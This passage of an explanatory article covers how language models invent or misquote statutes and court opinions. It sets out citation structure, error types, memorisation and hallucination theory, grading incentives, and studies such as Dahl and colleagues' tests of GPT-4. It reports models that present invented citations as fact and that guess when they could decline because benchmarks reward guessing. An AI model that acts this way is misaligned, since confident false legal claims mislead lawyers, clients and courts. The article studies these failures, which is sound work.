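# Errors in legal text written by language models: invented and misremembered statutes and court opinions

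## What a legal citation claims and the ways it can be false

Lawyers, people representing themselves in court and some judges now use language models to draft legal documents, which constantly cite statutes and court opinions. Some of the citations they produce are false. The opinion may not exist, or it may exist but decide something else. A statute may have no section with the number given, or the draft may rely on wording that the legislature has since changed.

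Lawyers made these kinds of mistakes long before language models existed. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, a study of software for finding false citations, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) mention a made-up citation in a federal case from 2009. Their software also found more than ten typing errors in the citations of appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021. But they judge that invented citations were rare until language models came into use.

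### Why legal argument depends on authority

A lawyer who tells a judge that the law forbids something has to support the claim by citing legal authority, meaning a source of law such as a statute, a regulation or an earlier court opinion.

In England, the United States and other common-law countries, court decisions are a source of law. Under the doctrine of stare decisis (Latin for "to stand by what has been decided"), lower courts must follow the decisions of the courts above them, and most courts also follow their own earlier decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a court follows a precedent because the earlier case is the same as the present one, and argues by analogy when it is only similar. Philosophers have found it hard to say when two cases are "the same".

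Only the holding, the legal point that the court decided, binds later courts. Judges' other remarks in an opinion are called dicta, and judges who lost the vote may add a dissent. A later court may find dicta, dissents, or decisions from another state persuasive, but it need not follow them. So it matters whether a quoted sentence comes from the holding or from elsewhere in the same document.

A statute binds through its wording. The court applies the text as it stood on the date that matters for the case, and one amendment can reverse the result. Most civil-law countries have no doctrine of stare decisis, and a legal argument there usually starts from the articles of a code.

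Courts also overrule earlier decisions, so a lawyer can cite a real case, describe it accurately, and still be wrong about the law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court’s Overruling of Constitutional Precedent* lists the constitutional decisions that the US Supreme Court has overruled over more than 225 years, and finds it difficult to predict when the Court will do so again. Lawyers check cases with a citator, a service that shows whether later courts have overruled, limited or followed a decision.

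### How a citation is built

According to a University of Houston-Downtown library guide, a case citation gives the names of the parties, the volume, the reporter, the page and the year. A reporter is a series of volumes that publishes court opinions. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, 411 U.S. 792, 799–801 (1973), the parties are McDonnell Douglas and Green. The opinion begins on page 792 of volume 411 of the United States Reports, abbreviated "U.S." Pages 799–801 are the pincite, the exact pages that support the writer's statement, and 1973 is the year of the decision. Lawyers call 411 U.S. 792 a reporter citation.

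The United States Reports publish the Supreme Court's decisions, so a citation to them can leave out the court. The Federal Reporter covers all the federal appeals courts, so a citation to its second series, F.2d, has to name the one that decided the case. For example, "2d Cir." stands for the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit.

Many opinions never appear in a printed reporter. Lawyers often cite these by a number from a commercial database, such as 2019 WL 1396975 on Westlaw. Some courts number their own decisions and paragraphs. For example, 2000 WI 80, ¶ 19 refers to paragraph 19 of the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision number 80 from 2000.

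A case citation thus identifies the same opinion twice, by name and by address, and the court and year serve as further checks. A reader who looks up the address can see whether the other parts match.

Statute citations are simpler. For example, 42 U.S.C. § 405(c)(2)(C)(ii) refers to a single clause in title 42 of the United States Code, section 405, identified by its lettered and numbered subdivisions. The citation has no page numbers, so it works in any edition, printed or electronic. Citations to state law usually begin with the name of the code, as in Cal. Prob. Code § 141.

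*The Indigo Book* (Romig, 2022), a free manual of citation rules, adopts a 1959 manual's principle that a citation serves mainly to help readers find and identify the authority. According to the Legal Information Institute's *Introduction to Basic Legal Citation* (2013), a lawyer who cites a case without further remark also implies that a clear holding of the court's majority supports the statement and that nothing later in the same case has affected the opinion's authority. If the court releases both "published" and "unpublished" decisions, the lawyer implies that this one is published. If the passage comes from a dissent, or a higher court went on to review the decision, the lawyer has to say so.

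Readers assume that a statute cited without a date is the version in force when the author wrote. They also assume that a cited opinion is the court's unless it is marked as a dissent. If a model leaves out the year of a repealed text or the word "dissenting", the citation is therefore false even if every character in it is correct.

### Language models and hallucination

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) describe a language model as a function from text to text. Given a prompt, the program builds its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on all the tokens so far, and the program picks one. When a setting called temperature is zero, the program always picks the most likely token, while higher values give less likely tokens more of a chance. Dahl and colleagues ran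 most of their tests at temperature zero and still got false statements of law, so random picking cannot fully explain the errors.

The model's probabilities for the next token come from training on a vast body of text. A model without documents or a search tool answers from memory, meaning what it retained from training. Other systems use retrieval, searching a collection and giving the model the passages found before it answers. In both cases, choosing the next token does not itself include checking what is in volume 995 of the Federal Reporter.

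Researchers call such false output hallucination, though they have not settled on one definition. Dahl and colleagues distinguish three kinds: output that conflicts with the prompt, such as a summary that mischaracterises the opinion the user pasted in; output that conflicts with the training text or does not follow from it; and output that conflicts with the facts of the world. A lawyer may welcome a new argument even though it departs from the training text, but Dahl and colleagues think that a model that misstates binding law soon loses its professional value.

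In legal text, a hallucination is a false statement, presented as fact, about what the law is or where to find it. The text may cite a case, statute or section that does not exist (a fabricated authority). It may also misquote a real source or cite it for something it does not contain (a misrepresented authority).

### Errors in citing court opinions

Liu and colleagues sort false case citations into five types, and illustrate most of them from American court filings.

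The simplest kind of false citation is to a case that does not exist. In 2025, a plaintiff without a lawyer in *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a federal case in Nevada, cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist. That citation had no volume or page number, but a complete citation can also be invented. Liu and colleagues made up 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 for their test material. It has a volume, a reporter and a page in the right order, but does not refer to a real case.

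In a case name mismatch, the name and the citation number belong to different cases. A lawyer in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* cited a Pennsylvania decision, *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs., Inc.*, as 2019 WL 1396975. That number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, from a federal court in New York.

A wrong pincite sends the reader to the right case but the wrong page, for instance to page 511 when the supporting passage is on page 514. Even an error of three pages can matter, because opinions are long and usually deal with several issues. The Legal Information Institute compares a citation without a pincite to directions that name the city but not the street address. In 2024, a federal court in Ohio warned a lawyer that it would disregard case citations without pincites.

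A misquotation puts words in quotation marks that the opinion does not contain. A plaintiff suing the games company Take-Two quoted a sentence about the courts' "inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct" from *Chambers v. NASCO, Inc.*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision, but the sentence is not in the opinion. Liu and colleagues made subtler misquotations for their tests by replacing a word or two with synonyms. For example, they changed a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" to one that "resides within those exclusions", which keeps the meaning but is no longer an accurate quotation.

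The last kind of error is misrepresented content, where the case is real but does not support the statement. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, the defendant's lawyer wrote that a Pennsylvania appeals court had emphasised in *Blackwell v. Eskin* that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. That case exists at the citation given, but it contains nothing about identifying the defamatory words in a complaint.

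A single citation can have several of these faults at once. Wrong pincites, misquotations and misrepresented content are all errors about a real authority. A mismatch is harder to classify, as an example from Liu and colleagues shows.

### A citation that looks sound: 995 F.2d 348

Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT models draft legal documents and then checked the case citations. They explain how they classified the citations using the example *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993).

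The citation's form looks correct. "In re" means "in the matter of" and is a common way to title a case about a subpoena. F.2d is a reporter for the federal appeals courts, which include the Second Circuit, and the pincite falls a few pages after the supposed first page.

The address, however, belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, also a Second Circuit decision from 1993, so even the court and year match the false citation. Its subject is quite different. An opinion published by the New York Courts cites *Malcolm* for the factors that decide whether several people's asbestos claims should be tried together.

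Another opinion from the New York Courts cites *Malcolm*, the asbestos case, as 995 F.2d 346 and quotes from page 354. *Malcolm* therefore runs from page 346 to at least page 354, and page 348 is its third page. No case called *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* begins there, and the pincite to pages 352–53 also falls within *Malcolm*. A search tool that matched only first pages would find nothing at 995 F.2d 348 and might report that the citation does not exist, while someone checking the printed volume would find the wrong case and report a mismatch.

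Neither result shows whether the Second Circuit decided some other case called *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* in 1993. If it did, the model gave a real opinion the wrong reporter citation, and the argument that relies on it might still hold. Otherwise, the authority is fabricated. To find out, the checker has to search by name, court and year and read any opinions that turn up.

### Errors in citing statutes

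A statute citation contains fewer details to cross-check than a case citation. It includes no parties and usually no court or year, so a wrong number tends to lead to another real provision, with nothing else in the citation to reveal the error.

The crudest error is citing a law that no legislature passed. The "Asbestos Joint Trials Act of 1994", made up here as an example, has a believable name and date, but Congress never enacted it. A model may also cite a nonexistent section of a real law. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems on Chinese legal questions, gives the example of "Article 1300 of the Civil Code", though China's Civil Code has only 1,260 articles.

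Other errors involve real provisions. Article 1062 of the same code governs a married couple's joint property, so an answer that cites it for their joint debts misrepresents it. An answer can also cite the right article but the wrong paragraph, such as paragraph 2 of Article 142 for a rule in paragraph 1. Zhou and colleagues also describe mistakes of rank, such as treating an administrative regulation as a statute or using a local regulation to override a higher-ranking one.

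An accurate quotation can also mislead by leaving words out. One example quotes a rule that a loan contract is formed when the lender provides the loan, but omits the phrase "between natural persons". The quoted words are in the code, but without that qualification they appear to cover loans by companies too.

Text that was once correct can also make a citation false if the law has since changed. The Legal Information Institute gives an example of how to cite superseded law: "Cal. Prob. Code § 13100 (2010) (prior to 2011 amendment)". If a model reproduces the 2010 wording and leaves out both parentheticals, the reader will take it for current law. A writer citing the Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which introduced Prohibition, likewise has to mark it "repealed 1933".

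Readers often can't tell from the answer alone whether a model has repeated old law or simply got the law wrong. Zhou and colleagues list as an error the statement that China's general limitation period for civil claims, the time within which a person must sue, is two years, when the correct period is three. That answer could be old law or a plain mistake, and it would mislead a client either way.

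### What a lookup settles and what takes reading

A quick lookup can show whether anything exists at the cited location and whether its name matches the one in the citation. That is enough to expose most invented cases and mismatched names, as well as the Article 1300 error.

A failed lookup does not prove that a case is invented. Many people check American cases on CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, but it returned no result for 132 different correct citations in the test material of Liu and colleagues. Free collections have gaps, especially for obscure decisions that carry only a Westlaw number, so a checker who finds nothing there should search elsewhere before calling the case invented. A failed lookup is stronger evidence for Canadian decisions after 2001, because the free database CanLII has generally complete coverage of them. One Canadian tribunal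 remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

To verify a pincite, the checker needs a copy of the opinion with the reporter's page numbers. Free copies often lack them because the numbering comes from commercial publishers. A full-text search will catch most misquotations, but it would miss the error in the shortened rule on loan contracts, since every quoted word is in the text. Looking up a superseded statute won't reveal the error either, because the section exists. Someone has to compare the wording with the text in force on the relevant date. To find out whether a case has been overruled, the checker needs a citator, and CourtListener does not supply that information.

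Misrepresented content takes the most work to detect. The citation to *Blackwell v. Eskin* gives the correct case name and location, so a lawyer would have to read the opinion and work out what the court decided to notice the error. Liu and colleagues consider this the type of error most likely to distort the outcome of a case.

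## How a model comes to invent or misremember law

A model that answers from memory builds a citation from what it retained in training, which ranges from the exact wording of some legal texts to little more than the style of others.

Errors arise in three ways. If the model retained nothing of a source from training, it invents something in a plausible form. If it retained parts of several similar sources, it may combine their details. If it memorized a text accurately but the law has since changed, it may reproduce the old version perfectly.

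### A citation, token by token

The citation *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993), discussed earlier, gives the volume and page of a different case. Once a model has written "In re Grand Jury", the next token is easy to predict, because many case titles begin with these words and "Subpoenas" is a common way to continue them. The volume number, which follows the comma after the title, is harder to predict because the form of a citation gives much less guidance there. If training did not tie a particular number to this title, the model spreads the probability over hundreds of numbers.

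The program still prints one of the numbers. At temperature zero it picks the most likely one, even if that number has a probability of 3% and the next one 2.9%. In the finished draft, it looks the same as a number that had a probability of 99%.

Each later token then has to fit the earlier ones. A federal reporter suits a title about a grand jury, so "F.2d" is a likely continuation of "995". The page number, again, could be almost anything, but the pincite must be slightly higher than the first page. Reporter volumes are published in chronological order, so volume 995 of F.2d points to 1993, and a model can supply the right year with no memory of the case. These steps and percentages are illustrative and were not recorded from a particular model. But they show why a citation can be false even when its parts agree with each other, because the model generates each part to fit the ones before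 it.

A model that guesses a volume and page at random is very unlikely to cite the right ones for the case it names. If a reporter series has 1,000 volumes of 1,500 pages, it has 1.5 million combinations of volume and page. If opinions average six pages, 250,000 of those combinations, or one in six, are the first page of a case. The rest fall inside an opinion, as 995 F.2d 348 does. A made-up citation therefore has a fair chance of leading to some real case, but only one combination in 1.5 million is the first page of the case named. Even if the year narrows the choice to 40 volumes, 60,000 combinations remain.

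### What repetition leaves behind

A model needs to have memorised such an address to get it right without looking it up. Researchers test for memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a text and checking whether it continues with the original words.

The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each correct token of a ten-token citation a probability of 95%, it produces the whole citation correctly about 60% of the time. At 90% per token, it reproduces a 50-token passage about 0.5% of the time. A model that reproduces long passages exactly must therefore assign nearly every token a probability close to 100%, which rarely happens unless it has memorised the text.

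In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They supplied 50 tokens from a book, calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 50 exactly, and counted the passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is strict, because reaching it requires a typical probability of about 87% per token. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the first few words were enough to generate almost the whole book.

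A model can also reproduce memorised text with small errors. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report that an early Llama model had a 14.3% probability of continuing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, but a 14.8% probability of continuing it with a slightly different wording, which it produced when the program always chose the most likely token. They also tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. The model could reproduce 1.42% of them exactly, and at least 2.57% when up to five changed, added or missing tokens were allowed. Many of these errors are in spelling or punctuation and are harmless in ordinary use, but in a brief, a changed word inside quotation marks is a misquotation.

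A model is more likely to memorise texts that appear often in its training data. Niimi (2025) studied this in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* by having OpenAI's GPT-4.1 list references to five papers on each of 20 computer-science topics, without a search tool. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. Niimi used a paper's citation count as a proxy for how often its details appear in training data. The model began to shift from composing references to recalling them at around 90 citations, and it reproduced them nearly word for word above about 1,250.

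Some details need more repetition than others. GPT-4.1 got titles and first authors right even for papers with fairly few citations, but it got co-authors and journal names right only for papers with about 1,000 or more. Volumes and pages stayed unreliable even for much-cited papers, and the accuracy of the year hardly depended on the citation count. Niimi suggests that people often mention a paper's title and main author in running text, but give the volume and pages only in reference lists.

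Courts usually print the reporter citation next to the case name, so the numbers of a leading case appear in a great many opinions, and a model may learn them from that repetition. The volume number also largely determines the year. A model has much less to learn from when later courts rarely cited a decision. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on recalling the authorities cited in a given opinion, and none scored above 7 out of 100.

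### Gaps, blends and old law

A gap in a model's memory is easiest to see when the missing fact has a fixed format. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. Kalai was born in the autumn, so all three are wrong, but each is a valid date in the requested format. An invented case citation can have the format of a real one in the same way.

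Blending can happen even when the model has seen the sources many times. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and both papers are widely cited. In Niimi's test, GPT-4.1 produced a reference to a 2023 paper by the same group called "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". The reference has the right authors and journal for the 2020 paper, but the title resembles that of a survey, and the year, volume and pages are wrong. Niimi calls this memory interference, in which the model merges two records because they are so alike.

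A model can easily make the same mistake with case names. Many criminal cases are called *United States v. Smith*, and one lawsuit can produce several opinions under the same name as it moves through the courts. A model that has learned parts of each opinion could attach the trial court's citation to the appeals court's reasoning, an error that a simple lookup would not reveal.

A model can also give outdated law because it remembers the old text well. A statute that was in force for twenty years is quoted in opinions, textbooks and websites, but the day after an amendment, the new wording appears in only a few places. A model trained before the amendment has seen only the old text, and one trained soon afterwards may have seen far more copies of the old text than of the new. Repetition in the training data helps prevent gaps in a model's memory, but in this case it also reinforces the outdated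 wording.

The distinction matters when checking for errors by asking a model the same question twice. A gap tends to produce a different answer each time, as with the three birthdays, but a well-memorised section that has been repealed may come back in identical words, which would look like confirmation.

### The share of facts seen only once

Gaps in a model's knowledge matter more when the model fills them with invented information. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that under certain conditions a model that predicts text well must do this, even if its training data contain no errors.

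The argument concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule. Arithmetic gives the answer to 17 + 25, but no rule gives the volume and page where a publisher printed an opinion, so a model has to guess them unless they appeared in its training data.

They also assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if groups of statements to which it gives a certain probability turn up about that often in real text. Ordinary training pushes models towards calibration because it rewards accurate prediction of text.

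The next step uses a statistical estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose that in a large random sample of statements about where cases are published, 20% concern a case that appears only once. The method then estimates that about 20% of further statements would concern cases missing from the sample. A calibrated model has to reserve roughly that much probability for facts missing from its training data. But the data doesn't distinguish those facts from the far more numerous falsehoods that are also missing, so nearly all of the reserved probability goes to false statements.

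With a probability of at least 99%, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from the calibrated ones. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a million documents each give the address of one case and 200,000 of the cases appear exactly once, so the once-seen share is 20%. Suppose also that miscalibration is 2 percentage points. With about 1.5 million false addresses for each true one, as in the rough count above, the third term is 0.02 points. The last term is 7/1,000, or 0.7 points. The model must then hallucinate at least 17% of the time when it generates such statements.

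Kalai and Vempala doubt that this explains invented references to books and articles. Authors promote their publications and indexes list them in many places, so few references should appear only once in the training data, and the bound then allows a rate close to zero. They suggest other causes, such as a model's limited capacity for storing so many details. Leading cases should also rarely appear only once, since later opinions cite them repeatedly. But a trial court's ruling that nobody cited may appear only once, especially since developers try to remove duplicate pages. Without a measurement of the share of court opinions that appear only once, the bound can't be calculated for law.

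An experiment in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) supports the basic relationship. Miao and Kearns trained very simple language models on 10,000 statements about films, each listing two actors, the title, director, genre and year. They set the once-seen share by varying how often each fact was repeated. As it rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. This increase is only half as steep as the once-seen share alone would suggest, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound allows a smaller increase when that happens.

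They then deliberately repeated some training examples, both for the simple models and for larger ones trained on short biographies. Repeating as few as 5% of the examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups tested. Repetition also worsened calibration, because the model became overconfident about the repeated facts.

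### From judging to generating

Kalai and colleagues derive a broader result by comparing the task of generating true statements with that of judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can be used as a judge by accepting any statement it gives a probability above some threshold. A model that judges badly in this way must also generate falsehoods.

To make this exact, they divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the sizes of the two sets. The judge faces a test in which half the statements come from the training data, which by assumption are all valid, and half are random picks from E. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. For any model fresh from this first stage of training, they prove:

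error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a statement from E, and the misclassification rate is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model generates a statement that the judge accepts and how often such statements occur in the training distribution.

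The judge accepts a false statement only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of false statements accepted cannot exceed the probability that the model generates one of them. If the judge rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the training distribution, the model must generate rejected statements 10% of the time, give or take δ. Valid statements can contribute very little to that figure, at most |V|/|E|, because each rejected one has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rest must be false. Adding the two contributions gives the bound, which has a factor of two because each kind of mistake can occur in only half the test.

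Suppose the judge gets 15% of the test wrong, δ is 3 percentage points, and false statements outnumber valid ones a million to one. Then at least 2 × 15% − 3%, or 27%, of what the model generates is false.

This also helps to explain why invented citations are so well formed. A model can learn the order of volume, reporter and page from examples, so it can easily tell well-formed citations from badly formed ones and seldom generates the latter. But it has no pattern for telling real citations from invented ones.

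For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a version of the once-seen bound in a more realistic setting, where the model answers questions and the training data include the reply "I don't know". The error rate is at least the once-seen share minus δ and two corrections. The first is tiny if each question has many possible wrong answers. The second is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, or about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for a hundred million. They also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most about the once-seen share, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum.

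### What the bounds leave open

Kalai and Vempala simplify their proofs by assuming that each training document contains at most one fact, that all these facts are true, and that the world does not change. Real training data contain mistakes, which models can repeat. Law also changes, so models can state old law, a problem the bounds do not cover. Both should raise the error rate. Another assumption could make the bound too pessimistic for law. The simplest form of the bound requires every unseen statement to be equally likely to be true, but a model that knows a decision's year can rule out most reporter volumes.

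The most important reply is that a model does not have to answer. Kalai and colleagues note that a program never hallucinates if it holds a fixed list of questions and answers and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The bound does not apply to this program because it is not calibrated, meaning that its output looks nothing like the text it learned from, in which people rarely write that they don't know. The theorems therefore show that a model cannot both imitate its training text closely and avoid false statements about facts it could not learn, not that hallucination is inevitable.

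After that first stage, developers train models further before release so that they answer questions helpfully and accurately. This training made GPT-4 less well calibrated, but a model could also learn to decline to answer at this stage.

But giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use a version of the same framework to show that a model very probably hallucinates if it assigns any probability to statements outside its training data. This holds whether or not the model is calibrated, and more training data alone does not fix it. A legal draft always needs new sentences but doesn't need new citations, so a program could let the model write freely and accept only citations found in a database.

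### Why models answer when they could decline

Models can learn to say "I don't know", but many still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 40% chance of being correct therefore earns 0.4 points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being correct raises the average score. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave only partial credit.

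One proposal is to state in the question how sure the model needs to be. If the required confidence is t, a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" exactly when the chance of being right is above t. The table shows the expected score for two answers, one with a 40% chance of being right and one with an 80% chance.

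| Required confidence | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 40% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (usual grading) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

In legal research, the penalty for a wrong answer should probably be high. If a model declines to answer, the lawyer has to spend some time searching elsewhere, but an invented case that nobody notices may end up in front of a judge. Usual grading treats declining to answer and inventing a case as equal.

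The explanation is plausible, but it rests on an argument about incentives rather than an experiment showing that models guess less when developers change the grading. Instructions alone have a limited effect. When Chen and colleagues told models to admit uncertainty, the models invented fewer authorities but did not recall more of the right ones.

Current models differ widely in how much they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it did not answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the firm's late-2026 list.

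A low rate means little if the model hardly answers anything, so Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon, also from Google, led it in late 2026 with 54 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, at 68%. If the index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable got about 22% wrong and declined about 10%. On the same assumption, Carbon got at most about 12% wrong, because its accuracy was no higher than the 66% scored by the third most accurate entry. Fable recalled more, but when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time instead of declining, compared with at most about a third for Carbon. The test covers several fields and does not measure case citations,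 so the rates for citations may differ. Still, the spread suggests that developers have considerable influence over how often a model guesses.

### Questions that assume something false

A user's question can make a guess more likely. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". These elves don't exist, so any names would be invented. A writer could stop and admit to having no idea, but such retractions are rare in training text, so a model that imitates that text will tend to supply names.

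Legal questions often have this form. Someone might ask for the leading decisions under the "Asbestos Joint Trials Act of 1994", the made-up statute mentioned earlier. The question assumes that the Act exists and that courts have applied it. The most typical continuation is a list of cases, and a model that produces one builds on that premise without evaluating whether the Act is real.

A false premise can also be much less obvious. A lawyer who asks for a case holding that a landlord must replace a broken boiler within 24 hours is assuming that some court has said so. If none has, the model should say that it found no authority, but the lawyer has asked for a case. Models have trouble recognizing that no answer fits even when they are given the choices. In a multiple-choice test in *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), six generative models still picked a holding in 38–86% of the items from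 which the correct one had been removed.

### Familiar names and the default refusal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, for the point at which it answers instead of declining. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they traced its internal workings using features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts.

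Lindsey and colleagues found that refusal is the model's default. A group of features that leads to "I don't know" is active unless something suppresses it. Features that respond to the names of familiar people and things suppress this group, so the model answers. The researchers suggest that many hallucinations occur when a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal, but the model has not retained the fact that the user wants.

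Ferrando and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. By changing these features artificially, they could make the model refuse questions about names it recognised, or make up details about unknown names when it would otherwise have declined. They found the features in the base model, before it was trained as a chat assistant, yet the same features also controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that the later training made use of features that already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

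Lindsey and colleagues did not study legal citations, so the application to law is a conjecture. Case names seem well suited to this kind of failure. Many cases are titled *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* or something similar, so the title is familiar, and that familiarity could suppress the refusal even if the model has not retained the citation for any of them. If the conjecture is right, models should decline more often when the parties have unusual names than when they have common ones, even when the cases are equally obscure.

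## What models recall of court opinions

If repetition in the training data largely determines what a model retains, models should recall leading cases fairly well and most other opinions badly. Dahl and colleagues tested this on four models from 2023. The error rates they measured are now out of date, but the patterns they found help to explain later results.

### Questions about random cases

Dahl and colleagues drew 5,000 published cases from each level of the US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals below it, and the district courts, where most federal cases begin. They spread the sample across years and, for the lower courts, across regions, so most were cases that few lawyers would recognise.

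The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 up to fourteen questions about each case, to be answered from memory. The easiest questions concerned facts that usually appear at the top of an opinion: whether the case is real, which court decided it, what its citation is and who wrote the majority opinion. Other questions required some memory of the text or of what happened later. They asked whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below, for a verbatim quotation from the opinion, for an earlier case it cites, and for the year the Supreme Court overruled the decision. The hardest questions asked for the facts, the procedural history, the legal question and the central holding, or whether two cases agree.

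The researchers ran more than 800,000 queries. On the nine kinds of question whose answers were in a database, GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time, with the other two models in between.

### Grading without a lawyer

There were too many answers for people to read, so for the nine kinds of question, a program compared each answer with existing records, such as Harvard's Caselaw Access Project and the Library of Congress list of overruled decisions. It matched citations by volume, reporter and page, and accepted approximate matches for judges' names and quotations.

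No database records the central holding of every case, so for the other five questions Dahl and colleagues looked for contradictions. They asked the model the same question twice at temperature 1, which lets the answers vary, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers were consistent. If the court allowed a search according to one answer and forbade it according to the other, at least one answer is false. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 pairs of answers by hand. GPT-4's labels matched theirs about as well as their labels matched each other.

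This method misses any error that a model repeats, so it gives only a minimum error rate. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of these answers about holdings against the opinions on Westlaw. They used one answer per case and chose answers without a contradiction where they could. The contradiction method had flagged 185 of the answers and passed 115. Only 42 of the 300 were correct, so most of the answers that had passed were false (at least 73 of 115). Because of how the answers were chosen, 42 out of 300 is not the accuracy of any particular model.

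### Errors, refusals and guesses

The table shows how often GPT-4 answered falsely when the prompt contained only the question. Dahl and colleagues tested central holdings on 100 cases per level, and the figures for those holdings are minimums.

| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a real case? | 20% | 24% | 17% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
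| What is its citation? | 62% | 73% | 61% |
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | 80% | 95% | 92% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 40% | 49% | not asked |
| Which earlier case does it cite? | 92% | 93% | 96% |
| What was the central holding? | 60% | 83% | 77% |

Some of these figures are poor measures of memory. The prompt for the second question included the citation, so GPT-4 could recognise a Supreme Court case from the reporter abbreviation, "U.S." The question of whether the court affirmed or reversed has only two possible answers, so a 49% error rate is no better than random guessing.

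When refusals are counted as failures along with errors, GPT-4 gave correct citations about 28% of the time for the Supreme Court, 2% for the courts of appeals and 0.4% for the district courts. The citation row makes GPT-4 seem to know district court cases as well as Supreme Court cases because Dahl and colleagues did not count refusals as errors, and GPT-4 declined 39% of the district court questions, against 10% for the Supreme Court.

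Refusals had an even larger effect on the error rate for quotations. When asked to quote a court of appeals opinion, GPT-4 declined 99.9% of the time, so its error rate was 0.1%. When Dahl and colleagues put three sample questions with correct answers into the prompt, it declined only 36% of the time and its error rate rose to 64%. The examples made the model answer more often, but it gave practically no correct quotations with or without them.

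Asking GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 whether a case existed was not a reliable way to check. All the cases in the main sample were real, so a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score, and GPT-3.5 nearly did. Dahl and colleagues therefore also asked about invented cases, such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*, 656 F.3d 262. GPT-3.5 accepted 66% of the invented Supreme Court cases and 97% of the invented district court cases. GPT-4 accepted at most 7% at any court level, but as the table shows, it also rejected about a fifth of the real ones.

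### Famous cases and forgotten ones

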